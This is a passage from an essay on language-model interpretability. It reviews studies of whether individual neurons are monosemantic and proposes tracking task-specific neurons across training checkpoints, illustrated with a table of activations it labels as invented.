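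The objection about definitions also applies to the claim about training, because with enough ingenuity someone can find a link between almost any two triggers. But some links are hard to spot. In another case from the essay that thezvi quotes, a neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses that looked like random characters. When decoded, the addresses contained "pr" words. To judge how often such links are meaningful, researchers could ask people to look for them both in a neuron's real triggers and in triggers taken from different neurons, without saying which are which.

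#### The companion paper and later tests

In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which appeared in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They grouped each neuron's activations by the other components that cause or use them. Most neurons had only one such group, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

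Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions of neurons by giving them to a language model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This is a stricter test than finding a plausible label, but the comparison passages were random text. A description saying that a neuron responds to arithmetic could pass even if the neuron detected only "how many", because random passages rarely contain either.

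The companion paper partly addresses the worry about incomplete descriptions. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run of the model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Descriptions based on strong activations therefore cover most of what affects the loss on average, though they could still miss a neuron's rare but important uses.

Shone and Dunlap, researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to the model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that contributes one concept at a time can still have unrelated triggers. One in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when a prompt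 is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels.

All of these audits examine finished models. They can show that a neuron's triggers are related, but not whether the neuron acquired them all at once or branched from one to the next. Telling these histories apart requires checkpoints saved during training.

Training also continues after a model has learned to predict ordinary text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared neurons in models before and after further training that gave them unusual behaviours, and concluded that this training reuses functions the neurons already had. A neuron that looks specific to following instructions may therefore have formed before the model saw any instruction data.

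### Following a task-specific neuron

None of these checkpoint studies tracks a task-specific neuron. Neuron 669 responds to a language, Wasserstein neurons support grammar in general, and Cammarata's example involves letters and a phrase. It is still unknown how neurons for arithmetic or summarization develop, or whether they go through a stage as simple word detectors.

To find out, researchers could select neurons by their effect on a task in the finished model and repeat the word-replacement tests at each checkpoint. The invented activations below show how a neuron that responded first to "how many" and later to other wording would differ from one that accumulated evidence from the start.

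| How the neuron developed | Test text | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branched from a word pair | Weather report containing "how many" | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Branched from a word pair | Word problem ending "What is the total?" | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accumulated evidence | Weather report containing "how many" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accumulated evidence | Word problem ending "What is the total?" | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

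By the late checkpoint, both neurons respond to word problems that do not contain "how many". They are easier to tell apart at the early checkpoint, because the branching neuron still responds only to that pair of words.

The researchers should also ablate the neurons at every checkpoint, since a model may start to rely on a neuron long after its trigger has formed. They should search each checkpoint separately, as Quirke and colleagues did. Kong and colleagues traced back only the neurons that stood out at the end of training, which would have missed most of the 229 German neurons.
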